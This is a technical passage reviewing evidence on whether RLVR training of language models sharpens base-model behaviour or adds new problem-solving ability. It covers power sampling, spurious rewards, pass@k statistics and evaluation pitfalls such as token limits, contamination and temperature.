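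Low-temperature sampling differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens each token's distribution without regard to what follows. Suppose a response can begin with A, which leads to one full response with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three full responses with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4² and B by 0.6², so it begins with B 69% of the time. The power distribution weights A by 0.4² and B by 3 × 0.2², so it begins with A 57% of the time. Compared with low-temperature sampling, the power distribution favours openings that lead to one likely continuation over openings that lead to many unlikely ones.

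Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would require summing over all possible responses. Karan and Du approximated it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The sampler generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything from there on. It then keeps the old or the new version according to a rule that favours text with higher probability under the base model. It does this ten times per block, which on MATH500 meant generating about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

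The comparison between the sampler and GRPO used two models that had only been pretrained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and one instruction-tuned model, Phi-3.5-mini. The GRPO runs trained on mathematics problems from the MATH training set. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Scores are the percentage of problems answered correctly with one response per problem.

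| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
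| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models. Low temperature alone recovered 67% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. The cases where power sampling beat GRPO are less informative. On HumanEval, it was compared with models trained on mathematics, not code. The GRPO run on Phi-3.5-mini barely improved mathematics and made programming worse, so it is a poor example of successful RLVR.

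Power sampling also matched GRPO only on single attempts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO at every k above 1, and it matched the base model's pass@k at large k. GRPO's responses were concentrated among those with the highest probability under the base model, while power sampling's were more spread out. The two methods therefore changed the base model's distribution in different ways, despite their similar single-attempt accuracy.

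Power sampling has done less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to the purely pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same α and number of rewriting steps. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.8% and ordinary sampling 9.6%, but always choosing the most likely token scored 13.3% with a fraction of the computation. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses that ended without an answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

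A defender of sharpening could blame the sampler, which only approximates the power distribution. A later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's gives this argument some support. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) reports better results from placing the rewriting points where the model is least certain of its next token than from placing them at random. But this argument also needs a limit, since someone can always propose a better sampler.

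### Sharpening and task rewards in the same training framework

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* compares sharpening with RLVR more directly, by using reinforcement learning for both. In the task-reward runs, the model was rewarded for a correct final answer. In the sharpening runs, the reward was the log-probability that the base model gave to the response, which requires no answer key. Both kinds of run used the same algorithm, training problems and number of steps. All the starting models were instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B trained for 500 steps on the MATH data, and Qwen3-4B trained for 1,000 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems.

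The table gives single-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 and for Qwen3-4B on AIME and HMMT, another student competition. "Best" means the best checkpoint saved during the run.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.3 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Power sampling, α = 1 | 47.7 | 22.4 | 16.0 | 5.5 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
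| Sharpening by RL, best | 63.5 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Sharpening by RL, last | 19.6 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Task-reward RL, last | 66.9 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

On MATH-500, power sampling came within about a point of task-reward training, and beam search, which looks for the single most likely response, beat task-reward training with 69.2%. On the competition problems, task-reward training clearly beat both forms of sharpening, and the paper reports that power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling.

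That last comparison is less reliable than it looks. With α = 1 the power distribution is the base distribution, so power sampling should match the base model, but it scored between 4 and 12 points lower on these tests. Something else in the set-up must have lowered its accuracy. Raising α from 1 to 4 added 5 points on AIME 2024, 8 on AIME 2025 and 1 on HMMT. The resulting scores are still well below those from task-reward training, but they do not show that sharpening hurts on hard problems.

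The sharpening runs eventually collapsed. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 38.2% to 1.9% while the response probability that training maximised was still rising, so a more likely response is not necessarily more accurate. Each extra token can only lower a response's probability, so a model trained to maximise it learns to write short responses, which leave little room for reasoning. Computing the likelihood over a fixed length largely prevented the collapse, and Llama ended at 44.5%.

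Stopping early avoids the collapse, but choosing the best checkpoint means scoring them all, which requires some use of the answer key. With checkpoints chosen this way, sharpening did surprisingly well on AIME 2024. Task-reward training raised pass@16 from 45.6% to 66.7%, and the best sharpening checkpoint reached 60.0%. Most of the rise in pass@16 therefore did not depend on rewarding correct answers.

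These results count against the claim that RLVR is equivalent to making a model more confident in what it already prefers. They don't count against the reweighting version, because its formula also uses the answer key. The reward formula raises the probability of a correct but unlikely response, while the power formula lowers it, so task rewards should be most useful where the base model is usually wrong, as it was on AIME and HMMT.

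### What spurious rewards show

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning with the information removed from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR and varied what they rewarded. Accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training, rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers and by 27.1 when they rewarded the majority answer among 64 of the model's own attempts. It rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer, by 13.8 when they rewarded any response with a boxed expression, and by 21.4 when they rewarded each response at random with a probability of one half.

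Under the reweighting formula, random rewards should have no effect. Every response has the same expected reward, so the factor exp(r/β) is the same for all of them and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The gain must come from the way the algorithm works. Shao and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits each update in proportion to a token's current probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Over many random updates, they argue, this favours whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, depending on the random seed.

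Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a useful tendency to write code. Before training with random rewards, it wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run it. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to more than 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4%, which is about 15 of the 21.4 points gained with random rewards. The same sentence cut the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama3.1-8B from 36.8% to 15.2%.

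Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the mechanism in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to act as a learning signal, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that accurate models are less vulnerable to random rewards because these models produce fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by accident. They also describe another group's work, in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

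Part of the gain may also be specific to the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen many of these problems in pretraining, and training on random rewards may have helped it recall answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several papers on such gains, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported scores for the starting models well below the official ones. They argue that better prompts and sampling settings would have produced some of the gains without training.

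Spurious rewards matched correct rewards only in a narrow set of cases. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models' training data, the spurious and weak rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Spurious rewards also did little for OLMo2 and mostly failed on Llama. Shao and colleagues warn in the abstract of their 2026 revision that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their experiment supports sharpening for Qwen2.5-Math on older benchmarks, but gives little reason to extend the conclusion to other models or newer problems.

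Shao and colleagues' run with correct rewards also allows a rough check on the mix of solutions. Their percentages imply that Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially answered 247 of the 500 problems correctly, about 198 with code and 49 without. After 150 steps it answered 391 correctly, about 175 with code and 216 without. The reweighting formula raises the probability of every correct solution, so the expected number of correct answers with code should not have fallen. The drop of 23 is not decisive, because these counts rest on one response per problem and the formula applies to test problems only by extension. But the model also stopped using code on many problems while getting better at solving them without it, which is hard to describe as a uniform boost to all correct solutions.

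### Random rewards and reachability

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use random rewards to measure what a model is ready to learn. They define its reachability as the highest expected performance that an allowed set of training procedures can achieve from its current state within a training budget B:

Reach_B(θ₀) = the supremum over procedures A of E[J(A_B(θ₀))]

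Here θ₀ is the starting model, A_B(θ₀) is the model that procedure A produces within the budget, J is performance on the task, and E is the average over the randomness of training. The supremum is the least upper bound, in practice the best that any allowed procedure can do.

Whether this helps to test sharpening depends on which procedures are allowed. If RLVR is allowed, no RLVR run can be expected to exceed the model's reachability, so "RLVR only reaches what was reachable" is true by definition. Mao and colleagues avoid this by allowing only procedures that never use the answer key during training. They prove that rewards drawn independently of the model's responses carry no information about which responses are correct. The average gain from these random rewards is therefore a lower bound on what the model can gain without training on the answer key.

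They applied this to checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B, all saved before post-training. Each run lasted 500 steps and used synthetic school arithmetic, so memorised test problems are an unlikely explanation for the gains. Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a percentage point. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average to a starting accuracy of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. Shortly into mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused data, random rewards added 26.8 points to a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

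The mid-training result is fragile. Four of the eight runs produced most of the gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. The averages are a fairer measure than some of the paper's other figures, which report the best of several runs, because choosing the best run requires the answer key.

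Two further experiments help to explain where the gains come from. In one, Mao and colleagues trained the last pretraining checkpoint and an early mid-training checkpoint on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. Training on the earlier checkpoint's responses raised its score by 0.6 points on average and the later checkpoint's by 4.5. With the later checkpoint's responses, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Chen, Li and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this difference by itself, because both models were rewarded for the same wrong responses. In the other experiment, the training questions were strings of random tokens. When an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the tokens, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Since no training question contained any mathematics, the training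 looks much more like it brought out an existing ability than like it taught arithmetic.

The checkpoint from the end of pretraining is the more interesting case for the sharpening hypothesis, because there the answer key made a difference of 75 points. Both the reweighting version and the budgeted version are consistent with this result if the model started with a 2.5% chance of solving each problem. The reweighting formula would raise that chance to 82% with β at about 0.19, and a model with a 2.5% chance would almost always succeed at least once in a few hundred attempts. But 2.5% is an average, and it could equally come from a model that always solves one problem in forty and never solves the rest, in which case the same gain would refute both versions. Mao and colleagues leave pass@k to future work, so their results cannot distinguish between these cases.

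## How many failed attempts show that a base model cannot solve a problem?

No number of failures can show that a base model's chance of solving a problem is zero, but a run of failures does put an upper limit on that chance. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability is 5%:

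(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% | 94% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 28% | 88% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 8% | 77% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | below 0.01% | 36% |
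| 4,096 | 0.07% | practically zero | 2% |

The same formula gives the number of attempts an experiment needs. Ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failures, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

This gives the budgeted version of the sharpening hypothesis the statistical rule it needs. In the earlier example, the base model fails 1,024 times and the trained model succeeds in 60% of its attempts. The base model's success rate is then probably below 0.29%, so training multiplied the odds of success by at least about 500.

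The bound applies to one problem chosen in advance. Researchers usually test hundreds of problems and then look at those that the base model failed, which selects for bad luck. Among 200 problems that a model solves 1% of the time, about 105 will go unsolved in 64 attempts, and each will look like a problem that requires a new skill. The simplest remedy is to draw fresh attempts on the selected problems. Researchers can also use a more conservative bound, which at 95% confidence rises from about 3/n for one problem to about 6/n for 20 problems together.

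A model that fails a problem 256 times may still solve it with more attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) examined 22 problems that a distilled base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts and that its *ProRL*-trained successor had failed 256 times. With 4,352 attempts per problem, the trained model solved nine of the 22. Some of these attempts used a looser sampler without the top-p cutoff, which may account for part of the difference. Because these were the trained model's failures, they show that claims of lost ability need the same caution as claims of new ability.

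Fitting a curve to a smaller sample doesn't avoid the problem. Success rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 will both usually produce no successes in 256 attempts, but in 4,096 attempts the chance of at least one success is 98% at the higher rate and 4% at the lower. Yang fitted a statistical model to results from 256 attempts, recorded its predictions for 4,096, and then drew the extra samples. For two of the five trained models, the point prediction was wrong about whether the model would be ahead of its base model.

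### Verma's one-problem difference

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, calls the evidence that RL sharpens rather than expands "decisive". Pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which on 30 problems means that the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19.

We can learn little from this difference, as an exact paired test shows. The test uses only the problems whose status changed and checks whether gains and losses are more lopsided than coin tosses would be. The trained model lost one problem and gained none, which is equivalent to a single toss. One toss can't show that a coin is biased, so the two-sided p-value is 1. This calculation and the one below use Verma's counts but do not come from the book.

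Verma relies more on the ten problems that the base model failed, all of which stayed unsolved after training. The zero-success bound applies here too, with problems in place of attempts. Zero successes out of ten are compatible with a training run that newly solves up to 26% of such problems, so the experiment is too small to distinguish a run that adds nothing from one that adds a good deal.

Verma narrows the claim, calling the result "decisive for our stack" and conceding that 30 problems give no tight confidence interval and that *ProRL*'s longer recipe remains untested. But the counts aren't decisive even for that stack. Verma also used the result to cancel a planned longer run, reasoning that more RL would only sharpen further. That may have been a sensible way to save money, but a 200-step run can't show what a longer one would have done.

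### Five questions gained and one lost

Zhai and colleagues overclaim in the other direction. They studied agents, models that act over several rounds, in this case by searching a set of documents. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k independent attempts, each with at most T rounds of interaction. When T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

A second budget matters because one search may depend on the result of another. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may first have to find out who the director is. Zhai and colleagues argue that no number of one-search attempts can make up for the missing second search. However, when the base agent could search only once, it still solved 67 of 100 such questions at least once in 64 attempts, perhaps because one document was sometimes enough or because it guessed.

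The experiment used three sets of 100 problems. Two came from HotPotQA, a dataset of questions that draw on two documents. Its comparison questions need two separate searches, and its bridge questions need a second search that depends on the first. For each question, the agent searched ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. The third set was a control of MATH-500 problems, attempted without a search tool.

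The base model was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Zhai and colleagues trained it by GRPO for 1,000 steps on 200 HotPotQA questions, half comparison and half bridge, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the official one. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the base model on 200 worked examples for the same questions, which they built from the dataset's notes on where each answer lies. The table gives the number of problems that each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts. Each attempt at a HotPotQA question allowed up to five rounds of search. The p-values were calculated from these counts and are not in the paper.

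| Problems | Base | Supervised | RL | Gained by RL over base | Lost by RL from base | Exact paired p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Comparison and bridge together | 159 | 158 | 167 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |

Six coin tosses split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time, so the bridge result alone is weak evidence of any gain in pass@64. Pooling the two search categories gives p = 0.04, which is suggestive, but the grouping was chosen after the counts were known. Pooling also doesn't support the claim that the expansion is specific to dependent searches. Zhai and colleagues describe a "small expansion" on comparison questions and a "substantial expansion" on bridge questions, but the gains and losses are identical in the two categories. Problems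 also change status easily in this kind of test. Six maths problems did so, as many as in each search category, even though training included no mathematics.

Other results in the paper are mixed. The RL agent solved more bridge questions than the base agent at every search limit, by two with a limit of three rounds and by four with limits of one, two and five. Each limit used fresh attempts, so sampling luck is a less likely explanation, although the hundred questions were the same throughout. However, a version of the RL agent saved 150 steps before the end of training solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the base agent.

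The base agent's success rate on each of the five new questions could have been as high as 4.6%. PASS@(64,5) is also the same whether an agent succeeds on a question once or 60 times. If the base agent fails all 64 attempts at a question, the RL agent would need at least six successes in 64 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary two-sided test.

The comparison between the RL and supervised agents is stronger. On bridge questions, the RL agent solved nine that the supervised agent missed, and the supervised agent solved one that the RL agent missed (p = 0.02). Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to how the agents learned, since both trained on the same questions. But the worked examples followed a fixed template, so better demonstrations might have narrowed the gap. There is much weaker evidence that supervised training made the agent worse than its base model,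 since it solved three questions that the base model missed and missed seven that the base model solved (p = 0.34).

They offer three measurements in support of their explanation that RL reweighted the base agent's existing strategies:

- They scored 200 successful bridge attempts by the RL agent with the base model. Its perplexity was 2.07 on the search queries and 3.08 on the reasoning, from which they infer that RL mainly changed how the agent used what it found. But prose may simply be harder to predict than a short query that repeats names from the question.
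- They counted distinct sequences of searches in 64 attempts at each question. The average was 40.1 for the base agent, 45.5 for the RL agent and 14.7 for the supervised agent, so RL preserved the variety that supervised training removed.
- They gave one agent's search results to the other and asked for an answer. With the RL agent's searches, both models answered 12 of 81 questions correctly. With the base agent's searches, the base model answered 10 of 77 and the RL model 11. Differences of one or two answers can't show where the improvement lies.

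### Testing whether two curves cross

Yang applied a paired test to the crossing pass@k curves that started the debate. The quantity of interest is the difference on the same problems:

D(k) = pass@k of the RLVR model − pass@k of the base model

A crossing means that D(k) is positive at some k and negative at a larger one. Separate error bars at each k can't establish this, because estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts and so rise and fall together. Yang therefore resampled whole problems, giving each one a random weight and using that weight at every k. This produces a band that contains the entire true curve with 95% confidence. A crossing counts as established only if the band lies entirely above zero at one k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

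Few published crossings meet the criterion. Yang tested nine public RLVR models with limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met the criterion, and none did after a correction for testing several models. The nine included the four mathematics models trained from Qwen2.5 and LLaMA that Yue and colleagues had used. All four curves crossed visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74, but only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met the criterion before the correction, and its band fell below zero by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

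A failed test does not show that the curves stay apart, though. With 1,000 problems and 256 attempts per model, Yang estimated only a 21% chance of detecting a late loss as small as the one *ProRL*'s model appeared to have. Reaching 80% would take 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps more than adding attempts, because the variance of the estimated difference over m problems is

(1/m) × (variation between problems + sampling noise within problems)

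More attempts per problem reduce only the sampling noise, while more problems reduce both terms. For one model pair, spreading about a million attempts over 4,000 problems gave an 88% chance of detecting the loss, compared with 49% when they were spread over 1,000 problems.

With a larger token limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang did establish crossings for two 1.5-billion-parameter models. DeepScaleR-1.5B was 7.6 points ahead of its distilled base at k = 1 and 2.0 points behind at k = 128, and *ProRL*'s model went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind. Yang did not establish a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models, one of which, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, was still 0.8 points ahead at k = 128. Crossings therefore occur for some models, but the evidence doesn't show that they occur with RLVR in general.

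Paired data also allow a direct test of the reweighting version of the hypothesis, which predicts the same change in the odds of success on every problem. The distilled base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After *ProRL* training, the model solved one problem 105 times in 128 attempts and the other zero times. This prediction strictly covers only training problems, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

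### Answers cut off by the token limit

So far the calculations have assumed that a recorded failure is a real one. When a model reaches its token limit before giving an answer, the checker marks the attempt wrong. Base models that write long or rambling answers lose more attempts this way, which usually favours the new-skill side by making the base model look less capable. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base on the same 1,000 problems under three limits:

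| Token limit | Base answers cut off | DeepScaleR answers cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible but not established |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | Established |

More than half of the apparent gain at k = 1 disappeared when the models had room to finish their answers. In a more extreme case, the purely pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers, and the RLVR models trained from it stayed far ahead at every k tested. Part of their apparent new ability may only be that they had learned to end their answers.

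A token limit can also bias the comparison against RLVR models. On programming problems, a limit of 2,000 tokens cut off 50% of the base model's answers and between 61% and 82% of the answers from two RLVR models. Both RLVR models scored below the base model at every k up to 64, but with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the results did not establish that either was worse. Researchers can correct for this bias by raising the limit until few answers from either model are cut off, and by reporting the percentage still cut off for each.

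### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A lucky guess has the opposite effect from a cut-off answer. It favours the sharpening hypothesis by making the base model appear able to solve a problem that it can't. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of guessing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME 2024, a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

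Wen and colleagues propose CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, and the final answer are correct. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, except that c, the number of correct samples, now uses this stricter definition. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check each one three times. They report results for solutions that passed at least one, at least two or all three checks, and they read some of the disputed cases themselves.

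On AIME 2024 and 2025, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-32B, the RLVR model trained from it, in ordinary pass@k, but DAPO-32B stayed ahead in CoT-pass@k up to k = 1,024. This is better evidence for new skills than a lead at pass@1, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. Three checks reduce the judge's random errors, but not the errors it makes every time. A large k also makes rare errors more likely to affect the result. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions and the base model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning 50 times, the judge has a 39% chance of accepting at least one of them.

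That kind of error would help the base model, but the judge may also be biased against it. Its instructions treat missing steps as errors, which penalises a model that writes short solutions even when its method is sound. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also mean RLVR teaches the model to write reasoning that this judge accepts. In a much smaller manual check, Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning behind most of the hard problems their base model solved. A firmer test would have people grade a random sample of solutions from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

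RLVR's advantage also depends on the base model. Wen and colleagues found no clear gap on AIME at large k, even by CoT-pass@k, between a distilled 7-billion-parameter model and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which was trained from it by RLVR. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, however, two RLVR models beat the same distilled base up to k = 1,024. Guessing rarely produces code that passes the tests, so tasks like these don't need a judge to check the reasoning.

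### Contamination

If a test problem appeared in the pretraining data, the base model may recall its answer after enough attempts, which raises base coverage and favours the sharpening hypothesis. Wen and colleagues found a larger gap between the RL-trained and base models on AIME 2025, which was released after their base model's training data ended, than on AIME 2024. They suggest contamination may be the reason. On MATH-500 the base model caught up, but without access to its training data they could not tell whether it had solved the problems or remembered them.

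Test problems that also appear in the RLVR training set favour the new-skill side, because the trained model has been trained on them and its base may never have seen them. Half of Yang's original 1,000 problems came from the set used to train DeepScaleR, so the later test used 1,060 problems with the overlaps removed. The safest test problems are newer than the base model's training data and absent from the RLVR training set.

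### Unequal prompts and budgets

An unsuitable prompt makes the base model fail on problems it could otherwise solve, so reinforcement learning appears to have taught new skills. Shao and colleagues, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 15 points just by making it begin its answers with a sentence about using Python. A prompt designed for the trained model may suit that model better than the base model. Researchers should choose a prompt for each model using separate practice problems, spend the same effort on both, and settle on the prompts before the test.

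Giving both agents the same limit on search rounds can also make the comparison unfair. On comparison questions, Zhai and colleagues' base agent answered 31.6% correctly in a single attempt with a limit of two rounds, but only 18.6% with a limit of five. Their proof that more rounds can never hurt assumes that the agent makes the same moves under either limit, which it evidently did not. Given 64 attempts at each comparison question, the RL agent solved 85 and the base agent 84 with a limit of one round. With a limit of five, which was used in training, the RL agent solved 86 and the base agent 82. Much of the apparent expansion on these questions therefore depends on the limit. A fairer comparison would set a maximum number of rounds and let each agent use whichever limit up to that maximum worked best for it.

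### Temperature

RLVR often makes a model's answers less varied. In Yang's own GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average number of different final answers per problem fell from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4. If the base and trained models sample at the same temperature, the trained model gains less from repeated attempts, which favours the sharpening hypothesis at large k. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature might recover some of the lost coverage.

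In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the bias may instead favor the RL agent. Their RL agent tried slightly more varied searches than its base. On bridge questions, it was also less accurate at k = 1 (33.5% against 36.3%) and moved ahead only from about k = 4. More random sampling could produce the same pattern, so a base agent at a higher temperature might have matched the RL agent's coverage. They tested only a temperature of 0.7 and list testing a range of temperatures among the most important experiments still to run. To correct for either bias, researchers should find the best temperature for each model at each k on practice problems, then compare the two models at those temperatures on the test.

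## Does reinforcement learning solve problems the base model never solved?

If a base model fails a problem in all n attempts, its success rate on that problem is probably below about 3/n. The budgeted version of the sharpening hypothesis predicts that RLVR will not raise this rate enough for the trained model to solve the problem reliably. The new-skill hypothesis predicts that the trained model will reliably solve some of these problems, and that the base model will still fail them on further attempts.

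A single success after training is consistent with both sharpening and a new ability. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, which gives it a 12% chance of at least one success in 256. If training multiplies the odds of success by ten, that chance rises to 72%. The problem will then often change from "never solved" to "solved", although the trained model still fails 199 times in 200. Researchers also have to count the problems that only the base model solved, because even two copies of the same model would each solve a few problems that the other missed, in roughly equal numbers.

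### More losses than gains

Wu and colleagues compared eight RLVR models with their starting models and recorded which problems each model solved at least once. For the first six models in the table, they sampled 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per maths problem, and 1,024 or 2,048 per problem on tests of programming, science, logic and factual recall. For OLMo, they sampled 256 attempts per problem. The p-values are not in the paper and come from a paired test on the counts of solved problems.

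| RLVR model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | Paired p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | below 0.001 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | below 0.001 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 0.003 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | below 0.001 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 0.01 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 0.34 |
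| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 0.14 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (vision) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 | 1.00 |

Losses outnumber gains for every model, and for the first five the difference is too large to be explained by sampling luck. But those five were trained from just three starting models, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they are not independent confirmations.

Some of the losses may be lucky guesses that became rarer as the models' final answers grew less varied. Wu and colleagues measured this variety as the entropy of the final answers, which is zero when every attempt gives the same answer, and found that it fell from 1.30 to 0.66 after *ProRL* training. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost 26 questions and gained 3. Some of those 26 may have been lucky guesses, because a model that names many different people or dates will sometimes name the right one.

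The imbalance is smaller on programming problems, where guessing helps less. Of the 323 problems in one LiveCodeBench release, ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost 21 and gained 10 (p = 0.07), AceReason-7B lost 6 and gained 5, and Skywork lost 7 and gained 5. These counts suggest that the two 7-billion-parameter models lost little real programming ability and gained very little.

The totals leave out the Reasoning Gym puzzles, where *ProRL* training helped most clearly. On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL-1.5B-v1 kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. Part of such a lead can come from formatting, because *ProRL* trained on these puzzles and its model had learned what kind of answer the checker expected. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the instructions and accepted more ways of writing an answer, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters. The lead remained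 after these changes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could already do the individual operations but rarely got all of them right in one attempt. On other puzzles, the base model overtook the trained model as the number of attempts grew. In a leg-counting task, the base model's score rose from 4% with one attempt to 40% with 1,024, while the trained model's rose from 28% to 30%.

Post-training with supervised fine-tuning can increase coverage. Wu and colleagues trained the purely pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts on each of 675 Olympiad problems, the supervised model gained 49 problems and lost 25 relative to the base model, while the DAPO model gained 25 and lost 61. The supervised model had the advantage of learning from solutions it had not written itself, so the result does not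 show that RLVR could have increased coverage from the same starting point.

### From no successes to reliable ones

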